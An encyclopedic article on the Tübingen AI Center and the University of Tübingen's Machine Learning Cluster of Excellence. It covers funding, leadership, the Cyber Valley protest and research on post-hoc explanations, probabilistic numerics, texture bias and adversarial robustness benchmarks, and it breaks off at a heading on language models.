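# The Tübingen AI Center and the University of Tübingen's Machine Learning Cluster of Excellence

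## What the two institutions are, who pays for them and who runs them

Tübingen, a town south of Stuttgart in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, has two large public bodies for research on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. One is the Tübingen AI Center (the Center), a research institute that the University of Tübingen hosts in cooperation with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS). The federal research ministry and the state fund it as a permanent institution. The other is the Cluster of Excellence "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science" (the Cluster), a research programme of the same university. It is funded for seven years at a time through the German Research Foundation (DFG), the main public funder of university research in Germany.

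Researchers at the Center work on learning systems themselves, especially on making them reliable under unforeseen conditions. The Cluster exists to bring such systems into the other sciences. According to *EXC 2064*, the DFG's public entry for the programme, it aims for machine learning "to take a central role in all aspects of scientific discovery" and for researchers to understand how that affects science.

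The Tübingen AI Center has 25 research groups and more than 300 scientists. The Cluster has 69 members, according to the University of Tübingen's *Cluster Team*, from fields as different as linguistics, geoscience and medicine. Adding the figures together would count many people twice. Of the 25 people on the DFG's list for the Cluster, which was apparently drawn up for the first funding period, eight also appear on the Center's team page.

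The Center and the Cluster have three neighbouring organisations. MPI-IS belongs to the Max Planck Society, which runs institutes for basic research outside the universities, and researchers at its Tübingen campus work on machine learning, computer vision and robotics. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen is a separate non-profit company, founded in 2023 with money from the Hector Foundation. The institute says that almost all its principal investigators have a second affiliation at MPI-IS or the Center. Cyber Valley, a consortium formed in December 2016, links the state, the Max Planck Society and the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen with companies such as Bosch and Amazon.

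### The Center's money and leadership

The Center began as a fixed-term project. In October 2018 the federal ministry then known as BMBF promised it some 6.6 million euros for an initial four years, according to the University of Tübingen's announcement, *Tübingen to host one of four new Competence Centers for Machine Learning* (2018). It was one of four such centres, with the others planned for Berlin, Dortmund and Munich. In June 2020 the federal government (Bundesregierung) put the ministry's funding for 2018 to 2022 at about 14.7 million euros and mentioned a pending request for roughly 2 million more in *Engagement ausländischer Geheimdienste beim Cyber Valley bei Tübingen*, its answer to a parliamentary question about Cyber Valley.

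On 1 July 2022 a permanent budget replaced the Center's project grant. Since then the Center has received nearly 20 million euros a year from the ministry and the state together, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Permanent funding for AI competence centers in Germany*. The federal share alone rose from under 4 million euros a year to about 10 million. The Center has no closing date, but the state's premier, Winfried Kretschmann, gave a date when he promised a specific sum. At the official opening in July 2023 he spoke of ten million euros a year each from the federal government and the state "until at least 2028", as Cyber Valley reported in *National Research Center for AI in Tübingen celebrates inception* (2023). The ministry, called BMBF in older documents, has since been renamed the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR).

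Matthias Bethge, who studies how machine vision fails where human vision does not, has led the Center since 2018. Philipp Hennig, who works on the errors computers make in numerical calculation, joined him as a director in July 2026. Bernhard Schölkopf, the co-director, also heads a department at MPI-IS and is scientific director of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. The three directors sit on an eight-member steering committee, whose other members include a vice-president of the university and Ulrike von Luxburg, one of the Cluster's two speakers. Three of the eight have their main post at MPI-IS.

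The two institutions also share computers through the ML Cloud, which the Center runs. Training a large model takes thousands of hours on specialised processors that few research groups could buy. The ML Cloud's two systems are Galvani, with Nvidia 2080 Ti and A100 cards, and Ferranti, with the more powerful H100 and a fast network that lets many processors work on one task. The Center reports that the ML Cloud has 430 active users across the Center, the Cluster and Cyber Valley.

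### The Cluster since 2018

The Cluster won its place in 2018 in a national competition under the Excellence Strategy, a joint programme of the federal and state governments, and started work in January 2019. A Cluster of Excellence is a collaborative project in one research field at one or more universities. On 22 May 2025 the university learned that the Cluster would have a second period, from 2026 to 2032. In *We Made It* (2025), the University of Tübingen named five partners for it: the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, MPI-IS and Tübingen's Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics.

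The DFG's entry gives no sum for the Cluster, so its funding can only be estimated from national totals. According to the University of Tübingen's *Machine Learning*, 57 clusters shared 385 million euros a year in the first period, an average of about 6.8 million each. From 2026, according to TU9, an alliance of German technical universities, the budget is 539 million a year for 70 clusters, an average of 7.7 million. Individual clusters may get much more or less than the average, but if Tübingen's is close to it, its yearly budget is less than half the Center's.

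The Cluster will probably end after its current funding period. The University of Tübingen explains in *Excellence Strategy* that clusters generally get two periods of seven years, and this is the Cluster's second. It will leave behind mostly people and posts. It established professorships for Robert Bamler, Jakob Macke and Mario Krenn, who develops AI systems that look for new ideas in physics. It also supported others, including Michèle Finck's in law and AI. Zeynep Akata, its professor of explainable machine learning from 2019, left for Munich in 2023. The University of Tübingen reported in *Cluster of Excellence Machine Learning a stepping stone for young researchers* that all nine leaders of the Cluster's junior research groups found follow-up posts that advanced their careers. That is a good record for a training programme, but it is the university's own account and doesn't measure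 the groups' research findings.

Von Luxburg, who works on the mathematical theory of machine learning, and Philipp Berens, who directs the Hertie Institute for AI in Brain Health, run the Cluster as its speakers. A steering committee supervises the work, and an advisory board helps with strategy. The Cluster's plans for 2026 to 2032 include three new professorships linking machine learning with physics, economics, and philosophy and ethics (University of Tübingen, 2026). It also plans network projects that pair machine-learning researchers with colleagues from fields such as medicine and cultural studies, with three or four doctoral students on each project. The university, the Cluster and AIMS also want to set up and run a joint research group in Kigali, Rwanda.

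### The research areas and their vocabulary

In its first period the Cluster divided its work into four areas. One of them, "Beyond prediction, towards understanding", starts from prediction, which machine learning already does well. A *model* is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. It might take in a brain scan and give a probability of disease. A computer sets the numbers by working through many examples, the *training data*, and adjusting the numbers a little each time so that the outputs fit the examples better. A *neural network*, the kind of model behind most recent progress, consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by its own numbers, adds up the products, applies a fixed rule to the sum and passes on the result.

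Such a network can predict well by relying on an incidental pattern in the data. If one hospital treats most of the severe cases, and its scanner leaves a faint mark on every image, the network may learn to detect the mark instead of the disease. Its predictions will look accurate until the hospital replaces the scanner, and they will teach doctors nothing about the illness. Researchers in this area aim to design algorithms that find causal relationships in data, which would give scientists a possible explanation as well as a prediction.

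"Managing uncertainty" concerns how far to trust a result. Suppose one star in ten of a certain type has a planet. An instrument registers a dip in brightness for 80 per cent of the stars with a planet and, by mistake, for 5 per cent of those without. Among 1,000 stars, 80 with a planet and 45 without show a dip, so an astronomer who sees a dip should put the chance of a planet at 80 out of 125, or 64 per cent. The probabilities of the possible answers given the data, here 64 per cent for a planet and 36 per cent for none, are called the *posterior distribution*. For a quantity such as the mass of a black hole, the posterior is a curve, and computing it exactly may take too long. Researchers then stop the computation early or approximate, which adds uncertainty that does not come from the telescope, called *computational uncertainty*.

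The area "Interface between algorithms and scientists" deals with the difficulty of understanding why a model gave a particular answer, which grows with the size of the model. A *language model*, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can contain billions of adjustable numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why it gave a particular answer. The same is true of large networks that classify cells or stars. One remedy is a *local post-hoc explanation*, in which a separate procedure takes the trained model and produces an account of a single decision after it has been made. A scientist who relies on such an account needs to know whether it accurately reflects the model, which is harder to establish than it may seem.

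"Philosophy and ethics of machine learning in science" covers how scientific discovery and the scientist's role change when algorithms play a central part in discovery. The Cluster set up an Ethics & Philosophy Lab for this work, along with a senior professorship for Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher of science.

It is not quite clear whether the four areas continued after the renewal. The University of Tübingen's *Research in the Cluster* dates them to 2019–2025. For the second period, the university has announced that it aims to make machine-learning methods more reliable, robust and interpretable, and to build automated learning into the whole scientific process. It gave the causes of disease progression and the behaviour of quantum systems as examples. These aims clearly continue the subjects of the old areas, with more emphasis on robustness.

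*Robustness* is how well a model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data, whether by accident or because someone altered them. When the Tübingen AI Center began in 2018, Bethge gave the example of a system meant to keep violent images off social media, which could pass them as safe if they were slightly pixelated. The Center also counts learning from few examples and inferring causes as robustness. The narrower sense is easier to test because an experimenter can change the inputs by a known amount and count the errors.

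### Policy posts, companies and a protest

Several of these researchers now advise governments. Finck is an independent expert on the Scientific Panel under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The panel supports the EU's AI Office and national authorities, including by advising on whether a general-purpose model presents a systemic risk. Such a finding can eventually lead the authorities to restrict or withdraw a model, according to the University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026). Kristof Meding of the Cluster represents the CZS Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Law, a young Tübingen institute, on the Act's Advisory Forum. Global Relay's *EU appoints members to AI Act scientific and advisory groups* counts 60 experts on the panel and 174 members on the much broader forum, so Finck's appointment is probably more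 influential.

In February 2026 the ELLIS Institute Tübingen announced that Bernhard Schölkopf had joined the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants. The panel supplies evidence to governments but has no regulatory role. It writes annual reports and shorter briefs on the risks and opportunities of AI for all member states, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Bernhard Schölkopf elected for UN AI Scientific Panel*.

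Other researchers have founded companies. In July 2026 SPRIND, the German federal agency for breakthrough innovation, chose ten European teams for a competition in basic AI technology, two of them from Tübingen. Ontic Labs, whose founders include Georg Martius, Wieland Brendel and Gerard Pons-Moll, wants to train robots with a model that learns from video how the physical world behaves. Feyer, which Krenn founded with Jonathan Klimesch and Sören Arlt, wants AI to design industrial hardware. The Tübingen AI Center announced in *Breakthrough for two University of Tübingen AI startups* that each will receive an initial three million euros, but SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) gives the amount as "up to" three million. Up to six teams will then get a further 8 million each, and up to three of those another 15.5 million. SPRIND takes no shares in return. The teams had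 to promise at least a tenfold improvement on some important measure, such as energy use, and the money is for finding out whether they can deliver it.

Closeness to business also set off a local protest against Cyber Valley. After a first rally in July 2018, about 200 people marched that November and students occupied a lecture hall, according to *(Antimilitaristischer)Protest gegen KI-Forschungscluster in Tübingen* (2021) by DFG-VK, a peace organisation unrelated to the research funder DFG. Many of the objections concerned only the companies, since ZF Friedrichshafen, Daimler and Amazon had military or intelligence customers and Amazon planned a research site in the town. Others were that firms might patent results that taxpayers had financed, under contracts that stayed secret. An objection to the university's own research followed when Marischka's *Cyber Valley, MPG und US-Geheimdienste*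 (2020) traced funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to the groups of Bethge and Fabian Sinz. The money paid for work on the visual cortex of mice that was meant to improve machine learning. The university replied that it had vetted the project beforehand and that the results were of no direct military or intelligence use, and Sinz called it free basic research. IARPA's own slides, which Marischka quotes, describe applied research for the intelligence services. This establishes who paid and why, but not that anyone put the results to military use. The protesters wanted the university's civil clause, under which research should serve peaceful purposes, to cover the whole technology park, and by DFG-VK's account the partners refused. Hennig has since conceded, in Cyber Valley's *2018* (2026), that the researchers "had never made an effort" to tell the town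 what they were doing. The main safeguard was a Public Advisory Board, which Cyber Valley set up in 2019 to comment on applications to a research fund of 5 million euros. Companies financed the fund, but academics had the majority on the committee that spent it. The board did not review grants from elsewhere, such as IARPA's. It now advises and encourages debate, and Cyber Valley's *Public Advisory Board* states that it has no authority to prevent research. Its spokesperson, the ethicist Regina Ammicht Quinn, is a professor at the university and appears on the DFG's list of researchers in the Cluster.

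## Mathematical results on explanations and numerical error

Ulrike von Luxburg and her co-authors in Tübingen have studied what a person can learn from a local post-hoc explanation. Their main results are proofs, which cover every model that meets the proofs' assumptions. Whether the results apply to the models that banks, hospitals and laboratories use therefore depends on whether those models meet the assumptions.

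Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.45. An applicant who scores 0.3 is refused and asks why. A *gradient* explanation gives the rate at which the score would change if a feature such as income rose slightly. *SHAP* takes the gap between the applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the features. A *counterfactual* explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income 10,000 euros higher.

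### When the bank writes the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations are of very limited use when the people giving and receiving them want different things from an explanation, as when a bank explains a rejection to an applicant. The bank can choose among so many plausible explanations that it can pick a convenient one without falsifying anything. This conflict doesn't arise between a firm that builds diagnostic software and the doctors who use it, because both want the same thing from an explanation.

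Their experiments on public datasets show how wide the choice of explanations is. For one person in US census data, SHAP attributed much of an income prediction to age, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, put the most weight on capital gains. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals. Explanations also depend on the choice of model. Two diabetes models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of one trained on random labels.

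SHAP also needs a reference group, which the bank picks. Say the score is income divided by 100,000 euros, and the applicant earns 30,000. SHAP gives income a value of −0.1 if the group's average income is 40,000 euros, but +0.05 if the average is 25,000. In the second case, the bank can list income in its refusal letter as a point in the applicant's favour.

These small demonstrations don't establish that any bank behaves this way. But the argument requires only that the choice exists and that an outsider has no standard for calling one explanation correct. Bordt and colleagues think there is no such standard, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. They add that an examiner who can run test cases on the model doesn't need the explanations, and would do better to check directly whether, for example, it treats men and women differently. They exempt cooperative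 uses such as debugging and scientific exploration from most of this criticism.

### When an explanation rules something out

A problem remains even if the bank is honest. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) assume that the bank means well and computes its explanations perfectly, and ask whether the applicant knows more about the model after receiving them.

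The applicant starts with a set of functions that the model might be. After receiving the score of 0.3, the applicant can rule out every function that would give them a different score. The remaining functions form the prediction set. The explanation then lets the applicant rule out every function that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves the explanation set. If the two sets are the same, the explanation is trivial. An explanation that only repeats the score is trivial in this sense, although it is perfectly faithful to the model.

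A slightly smaller set is not enough, however, because the explanation may have removed only a few freak functions. Günther and colleagues therefore compare the sets by their *Rademacher complexity*, which is their capacity to fit random labels. Draw n applicants at random and toss a coin for each to assign a label of +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set whose scores match the labels best. The complexity is the average quality of that best match:

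R(F) = average of [ the largest value, over all f in F, of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is an applicant and σᵢ is the applicant's random label. An explanation is *informative* if the explanation set has strictly lower complexity than the prediction set.

By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with bounded values. A function that outputs 0.3 for the applicant and matches the random labels well can be bent to have the reported slope at the applicant. The bend can be confined to a neighbourhood so small that none of the n random applicants falls inside. The bent function belongs to the explanation set and matches the labels as well as before, so the capacity has not fallen.

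Limiting the slope is not enough to change this. If the slope can never exceed 3 in size, the score 0.1 further along must lie between 0 and 0.6, but the applicant knew that before asking. A reported slope of 2 hardly helps, since the function may turn sharply just past the point where the bank measured it. The slope becomes informative once there is also a limit on how fast it can change. If the second derivative is at most 1 in size, the score 0.1 further along is 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5, with an error of at most ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005. The applicant can then be sure that this change would have secured the loan.

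Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is also uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of any depth, even though SHAP draws on the scores of the whole population and a gradient depends on a single point. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the largest number of questions anyone faces. The applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of people, real or hypothetical, who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can fit any random labels inside boxes so small that they contain no such people, and use the rest of the space to produce the required SHAP values. Limiting the depth limits the number of boxes, so SHAP becomes informative for large enough n.

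Counterfactuals fail for a simpler reason. When the bank reports that 10,000 euros more would have been enough, it reveals the decision at one more point, and a flexible function can fit that point without losing any capacity. The explanation would be informative, even for arbitrary continuous functions, if the bank also guaranteed that no smaller change of any kind would have worked. Everyone who differs from the applicant by less than that would then have to be refused too, so the explanation would reveal the decision across a whole region. Practical software searches for a nearby point with a different outcome but does not guarantee that it is the nearest.

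This last result also exposes a weakness in the definition. A true statement that 10,000 euros more would have secured the loan is useful to someone who wants the loan next year, whether or not it reveals anything about other customers. The applicant can't use it to show that the bank discriminates, because that requires knowing how the model treats other people. In reply to a similar objection, Günther and colleagues argue that explanation algorithms themselves probe the model at other points, and that one can't judge an algorithm by looking at each explanation in isolation. That seems right for auditing but less so for personal advice.

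It is also unclear how many real models the negative results apply to. Banks don't use arbitrary differentiable functions, and Günther and colleagues cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature. Their definition covers only whether an explanation is informative, not how informative it is, so it can't yet be used to determine whether a given model's curvature is low enough. They suggest that developers use simple models or supply more information with each explanation, such as a guarantee that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the applicant. The applicant would then have to trust the guarantee or find someone who can check it.

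### Checking explanations from outside

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out how much data such a check would take. The auditor could be a regulator or a group of customers who pool their letters from the bank. The auditor has a random sample of n applicants, with the decision and explanation each received, but can't look inside the model or test it on invented applicants.

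An explanation here consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model there, such as "the bank refuses everyone in this income and age bracket". The rule's *local loss* is the share of people in the region for whom its decision differs from the model's. The auditor chooses a threshold γ, say 10 per cent, and tries to estimate the *explainability loss*, the share of all applicants whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ. The *locality* λ, the share of the population inside the smallest region that the explanations use, determines how difficult this is.

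The auditor tolerates a relative error ε₁ in the threshold and an error ε₂ in the final estimate. Let ε be the larger of the two. If both are below 1/48 and γ is below 1/3, then for every auditing method there is a model and a set of explanations with locality λ on which the method gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time, as long as

n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. The theorem also needs some mild conditions on the data. In the other direction, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a method that succeeds with high probability once n reaches about

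1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The data requirement therefore grows roughly as 1/λ in both bounds. The reason is that the auditor can test a rule only on other people in its region, and small regions rarely contain any.

The share of the population in a region shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. With 30 independent features, each spread evenly over its range, a box that covers half the range of every feature holds (1/2)³⁰ of the population, or about one person in a billion. Among a million applicants, the chance of finding even one other person in a given box is about 0.1 per cent. Real features are not independent (people with high incomes tend to have high rents), so real boxes will usually hold more people.

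Making the regions larger may make the explanations inaccurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with data on three concentric spheres, where the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the other two spheres to the other class. Any linear rule for a ball around a point on the outer sphere either errs on at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 30, that is less than two parts in 100 trillion.

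The lower bound describes a worst case. Many actual explanations may be easier to audit, but an auditor who distrusts the bank can't assume that. The result doesn't cover SHAP because SHAP provides no region or rule. Explanations that pass the audit may still mislead in other ways.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg propose giving auditors more access, either to the model itself or to its training data. In the 30-feature example, an auditor who can query the model could make up 1,000 applicants inside the box and estimate the rule's error rate to within about three percentage points, however small the box. But Bordt and colleagues' point from 2022 then applies, because an auditor with that much access could test the bank's decisions without using its explanations.

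### Replies, other approaches and Article 86

Defenders of post-hoc explanations mostly have a different purpose. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, wanted to help people understand, contest and alter decisions without having to look inside the model. The theorems leave the aim of altering decisions largely intact, provided that the counterfactual is true. Contesting a decision is harder, because the bank chooses which counterfactual to send.

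Other researchers accept the criticism and try to repair the methods. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) found that SHAP-type values and LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case, cannot reliably detect the locally important features, even when the computation is exact and the features are independent. Their alternative divides the data into regions where similar features matter and computes importance within each region. In Günther and colleagues' theorems, some explanations are informative because they describe a region instead of a point. Amoukou and Brunel's method resembles these, although they aimed to improve the attributions, not to meet the theorems' definition of informativeness.

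Von Luxburg's group has also moved towards narrower claims. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) proposes treating an explanation like a mean or a p-value, as a summary that answers one specific question. Counterfactuals meet this standard, but feature attributions such as SHAP mostly do not, because the various methods are all presented as showing which features are "important" and yet they disagree. The proposal extends to *mechanistic interpretability*, in which researchers study the activity inside a network to work out how it computes its answers. The theorems on single decisions do not apply to that research, but one can still ask what question a given measurement answers.

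Explanations can also mislead in science, where nobody need be hiding anything. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) points out that a model can predict a phenomenon correctly, and an explanation can describe the model correctly, even though the model works quite differently from the phenomenon. The explanation can then suggest a hypothesis about the phenomenon, but that hypothesis needs outside evidence. Mario Krenn's work in physics partly avoids this problem because the AI's output is a design that a physicist can read and test.

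The legal stakes are highest for people like the loan applicant. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Most of the Act, including the chapter with Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify these systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. It is unclear whether an applicant can use Article 86 before then.

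The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, which may be the case for fully automated credit decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a case about an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down. The judges held that the customer was entitled to an explanation that made it possible to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment rests on EU data protection law and refers to the "procedure and principles actually applied", as datenschutz notizen quotes it.

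Neither text mentions SHAP or any other method. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local post-hoc explanations are suitable for high-risk uses under the Act. The court's word "actually" supports this view, since a list of SHAP values is not the procedure by which the bank reached its decision. A bank could state the rule it applied if it used a short decision tree, but would find this harder with a large neural network. Michèle Finck, who sits on the Act's Scientific Panel, should be familiar with this difficulty because she co-wrote the 2022 paper. The mathematical results give an applicant's lawyer good reason to ask for more than a list of important features, though they don't settle what courts will accept as meaningful.

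### Treating a calculation as evidence

Even a model that everyone understands can give misleading results if the computer has not finished the calculation. Philipp Hennig works on *probabilistic numerics*, which treats the result of a calculation as an unknown quantity and each step as evidence about it. To find the area under a curve, for example, a computer evaluates the curve at a few points. Many curves with different areas fit these values, so the method returns a posterior distribution over the area instead of a single number. Under one simple assumption about the curve, the mean of that distribution equals the answer given by the trapezoidal rule, a standard textbook method. The probabilistic method also estimates how far off that answer may be.

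The idea has gone furthest with *Gaussian processes*, models that give both a prediction and a variance for every point, such as the temperature at places between weather stations. Exact predictions from n measurements require the solution of n linear equations, and the work grows with the cube of n, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. Researchers therefore approximate, and the variance they report usually leaves out the error this introduces. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues, Hennig among them, included it in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (2022). Their total variance at a point x has two parts:

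total variance = [ k(x,x) − k(x,X) K⁻¹ k(X,x) ] + [ k(x,X) (K⁻¹ − C) k(X,x) ]

Here k(x,x) is the variance at x before any measurement, and k(x,X) lists how strongly x varies together with each measured point. K holds the same information for all pairs of measured points, plus the measurement noise, and C is the computer's current approximation to the inverse of K. The left bracket is the uncertainty due to limited data. The right bracket is computational uncertainty, which shrinks to zero as C approaches K⁻¹. K⁻¹ cancels when the brackets are added, so the computer can give the total without finding the exact inverse, but it can't report the two parts separately until it has done the full calculation.

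Suppose two weather stations, A and B, are so far apart that their temperatures are uncorrelated. The temperature at each has a prior variance of 1, each reading has a noise variance of 0.25, and the computer has processed only the reading from A. The variance is then 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2 at A and still 1 at B. An exact calculation would also give 0.2 at B, so 0.8 of the variance there is computational. A program that reported 0.2 for both stations would understate the uncertainty at B, because it had not yet processed that reading.

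Wenger and colleagues proved that the total variance is a tight worst-case bound on the squared error of the prediction, for functions that fit the prior assumptions. They also reported better predictions on benchmark datasets. The computation their method required still grew with the square of n. *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024), by Wenger, Wu and colleagues, introduced a version whose computation grows only in proportion to n. This version could outperform three leading approximations on medium to large datasets, and fitting it to 1.8 million data points took a few hours on a single graphics processor. Stopping the computation early still makes the prediction less certain, but the reported uncertainty accounts for the computation left undone.

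Numerical analysts have long had another way to track such errors. They put the unfinished solution back into the equations, measure the mismatch and use it to derive a bound on the error. Suppose station B reads 0.5 above the expected temperature. The unfinished calculation has not used this reading, so the mismatch is 0.5, and dividing by the noise variance of 0.25 gives a bound of 2 on the error in the solution. The true error is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, so the bound is valid but five times too wide. If B had read only 0.01 above the expected temperature, the bound would have dropped to 0.04, whereas the computational variance stays at 0.8 whatever the reading. The bound also holds if the prior assumptions describe the weather badly. It is therefore often the better tool for deciding when to stop a calculation, and it takes little computation. The variance is more useful to someone choosing between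 buying another weather station and running the computer for longer, because it puts missing data and missing computation on the same scale.

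## Controlled experiments on robustness and on how AI is tested

Several groups in Tübingen have run experiments to find out what a large network has learned from a million photographs, because no theorem can establish this. They change one thing, such as the test images or the training data, and measure how the model's answers change.

### Shape and texture

People recognise a cat mostly by its outline, and many researchers assumed that neural networks did too. Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge, Wieland Brendel and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used style transfer, a technique Bethge had helped to invent, to repaint pictures with the surface patterns of other pictures. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, so answering "cat" indicates reliance on shape and answering "elephant" indicates reliance on texture.

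The test set of 1,280 images combines shapes from 160 pictures with textures from 48, across 16 categories such as boats and clocks, according to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026). The result is a single number:

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Here nₛ is the number of images for which the answer matches the shape, and nₜ is the number for which it matches the texture. People had a shape bias of about 96 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent for ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet photographs.

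Geirhos and his co-authors then re-rendered every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. They trained the same type of network on the new images, and its shape bias rose to 81 per cent. Since the network's design had not changed, its original bias towards texture must have come largely from the training images.

The retrained network also performed better on images with noise and other distortions, which the team attributed to its use of shape. The evidence for that explanation was weaker, because repainting the pictures also makes them more varied. Mummadi and colleagues separated the two effects in a 2021 paper, *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, and concluded that the variety of styles explained the improvement and the shape bias was a by-product.

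The study appeared in November 2018, when the Center was just starting and the Cluster had not yet begun work. In 2020 much of the same team named the general problem *shortcut learning*, which means learning decision rules that do well on a standard test but fail under other conditions. For example, a network might learn to detect a hospital's scanner instead of the disease.

Other researchers doubt that the original images measure what they are supposed to. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so a cat with the texture of elephant skin appears against a background of the same texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) varied the number of pixels that carried each cue and found that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the amount of texture in the image. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves found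 a weaker texture bias when they filled an object's silhouette with a texture instead of using style transfer, although they considered those images harder to interpret. The choice of images also mattered in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), where networks had a lower shape bias on a new set of images than on an adapted version of the old one.

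The formula also leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose a network names the shape in 30 images out of 100, the texture in 10 and neither in the other 60. Its shape bias is 75 per cent, the same as for a network that names the shape in 75 images and the texture in 25.

On the original test, newer models have closed much of the gap. Google researchers reported a shape bias of 87 per cent in 2023 for a vision model with 22 billion adjustable numbers. By 2025, researchers were debating whether the older networks had ever been biased towards texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the texture in the mixed images also carries colour and pieces of outline. The researchers removed shape, texture or colour from pictures one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. The networks depended mainly on local shape, meaning small stretches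 of contour, and newer designs depended on it less. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite images more on texture. People and the networks of 2018 did answer differently when they saw the same pictures, but "texture bias" is probably too simple a name for the difference, and it does not apply to every kind of image.

### Retesting claims of robustness

A classifier can also fail when someone alters a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. *Robust accuracy* is the share of pictures the classifier gets right under every permitted change.

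Nobody can measure the share of robust pictures directly, because each picture has 3,072 colour values with up to 17 permitted settings apiece, which gives as many as 17³⁰⁷² versions. Testers therefore run a program that searches for a harmful change, and they count the picture as robust if the search fails. The result is an upper limit on the true share, and a poor search makes it too high. Until 2020 the inventors of a defence usually chose the search and its settings themselves. Some defences made harmful changes harder for a particular search to find without making them any rarer.

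Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who worked at the University of Tübingen with funding from both the Center and the Cluster, published a standard test called AutoAttack in 2020. It runs four searches that work on different principles and need no tuning by the user, and it counts a picture as robust only if all four fail. They retested more than 50 published models, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. One defence fell from about 61 per cent to 37 per cent, and another from about 32 per cent to almost zero.

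Later that year Croce, Hein and colleagues set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack and offers many of the models for download. Maksym Andriushchenko, then in Lausanne and now in Tübingen, was one of its main authors. The leaderboard excludes some designs, such as classifiers that answer partly at random, because the standard searches give unreliable results on them. If someone finds a stronger search for a particular model, the maintainers can enter the lower robustness score.

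Robust accuracy has risen slowly since then. The best model in the 2020 retest classified about 60 per cent of altered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. By 2024 the record was about 75 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered pictures was close to 100. Bartoldson and colleagues, who held the record for part of that year, estimated in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that robust accuracy would level off at about 90 per cent even with larger models and more data. People levelled off near the same figure. Some permitted changes leave a picture that no longer clearly shows the original object, so the last ten points may be due to a fault in the test.

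A high leaderboard rank is good evidence that a classifier can withstand small changes of one defined kind, but much weaker evidence that it can withstand a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few colour values by a large amount.

### The same preparation for old and new language models

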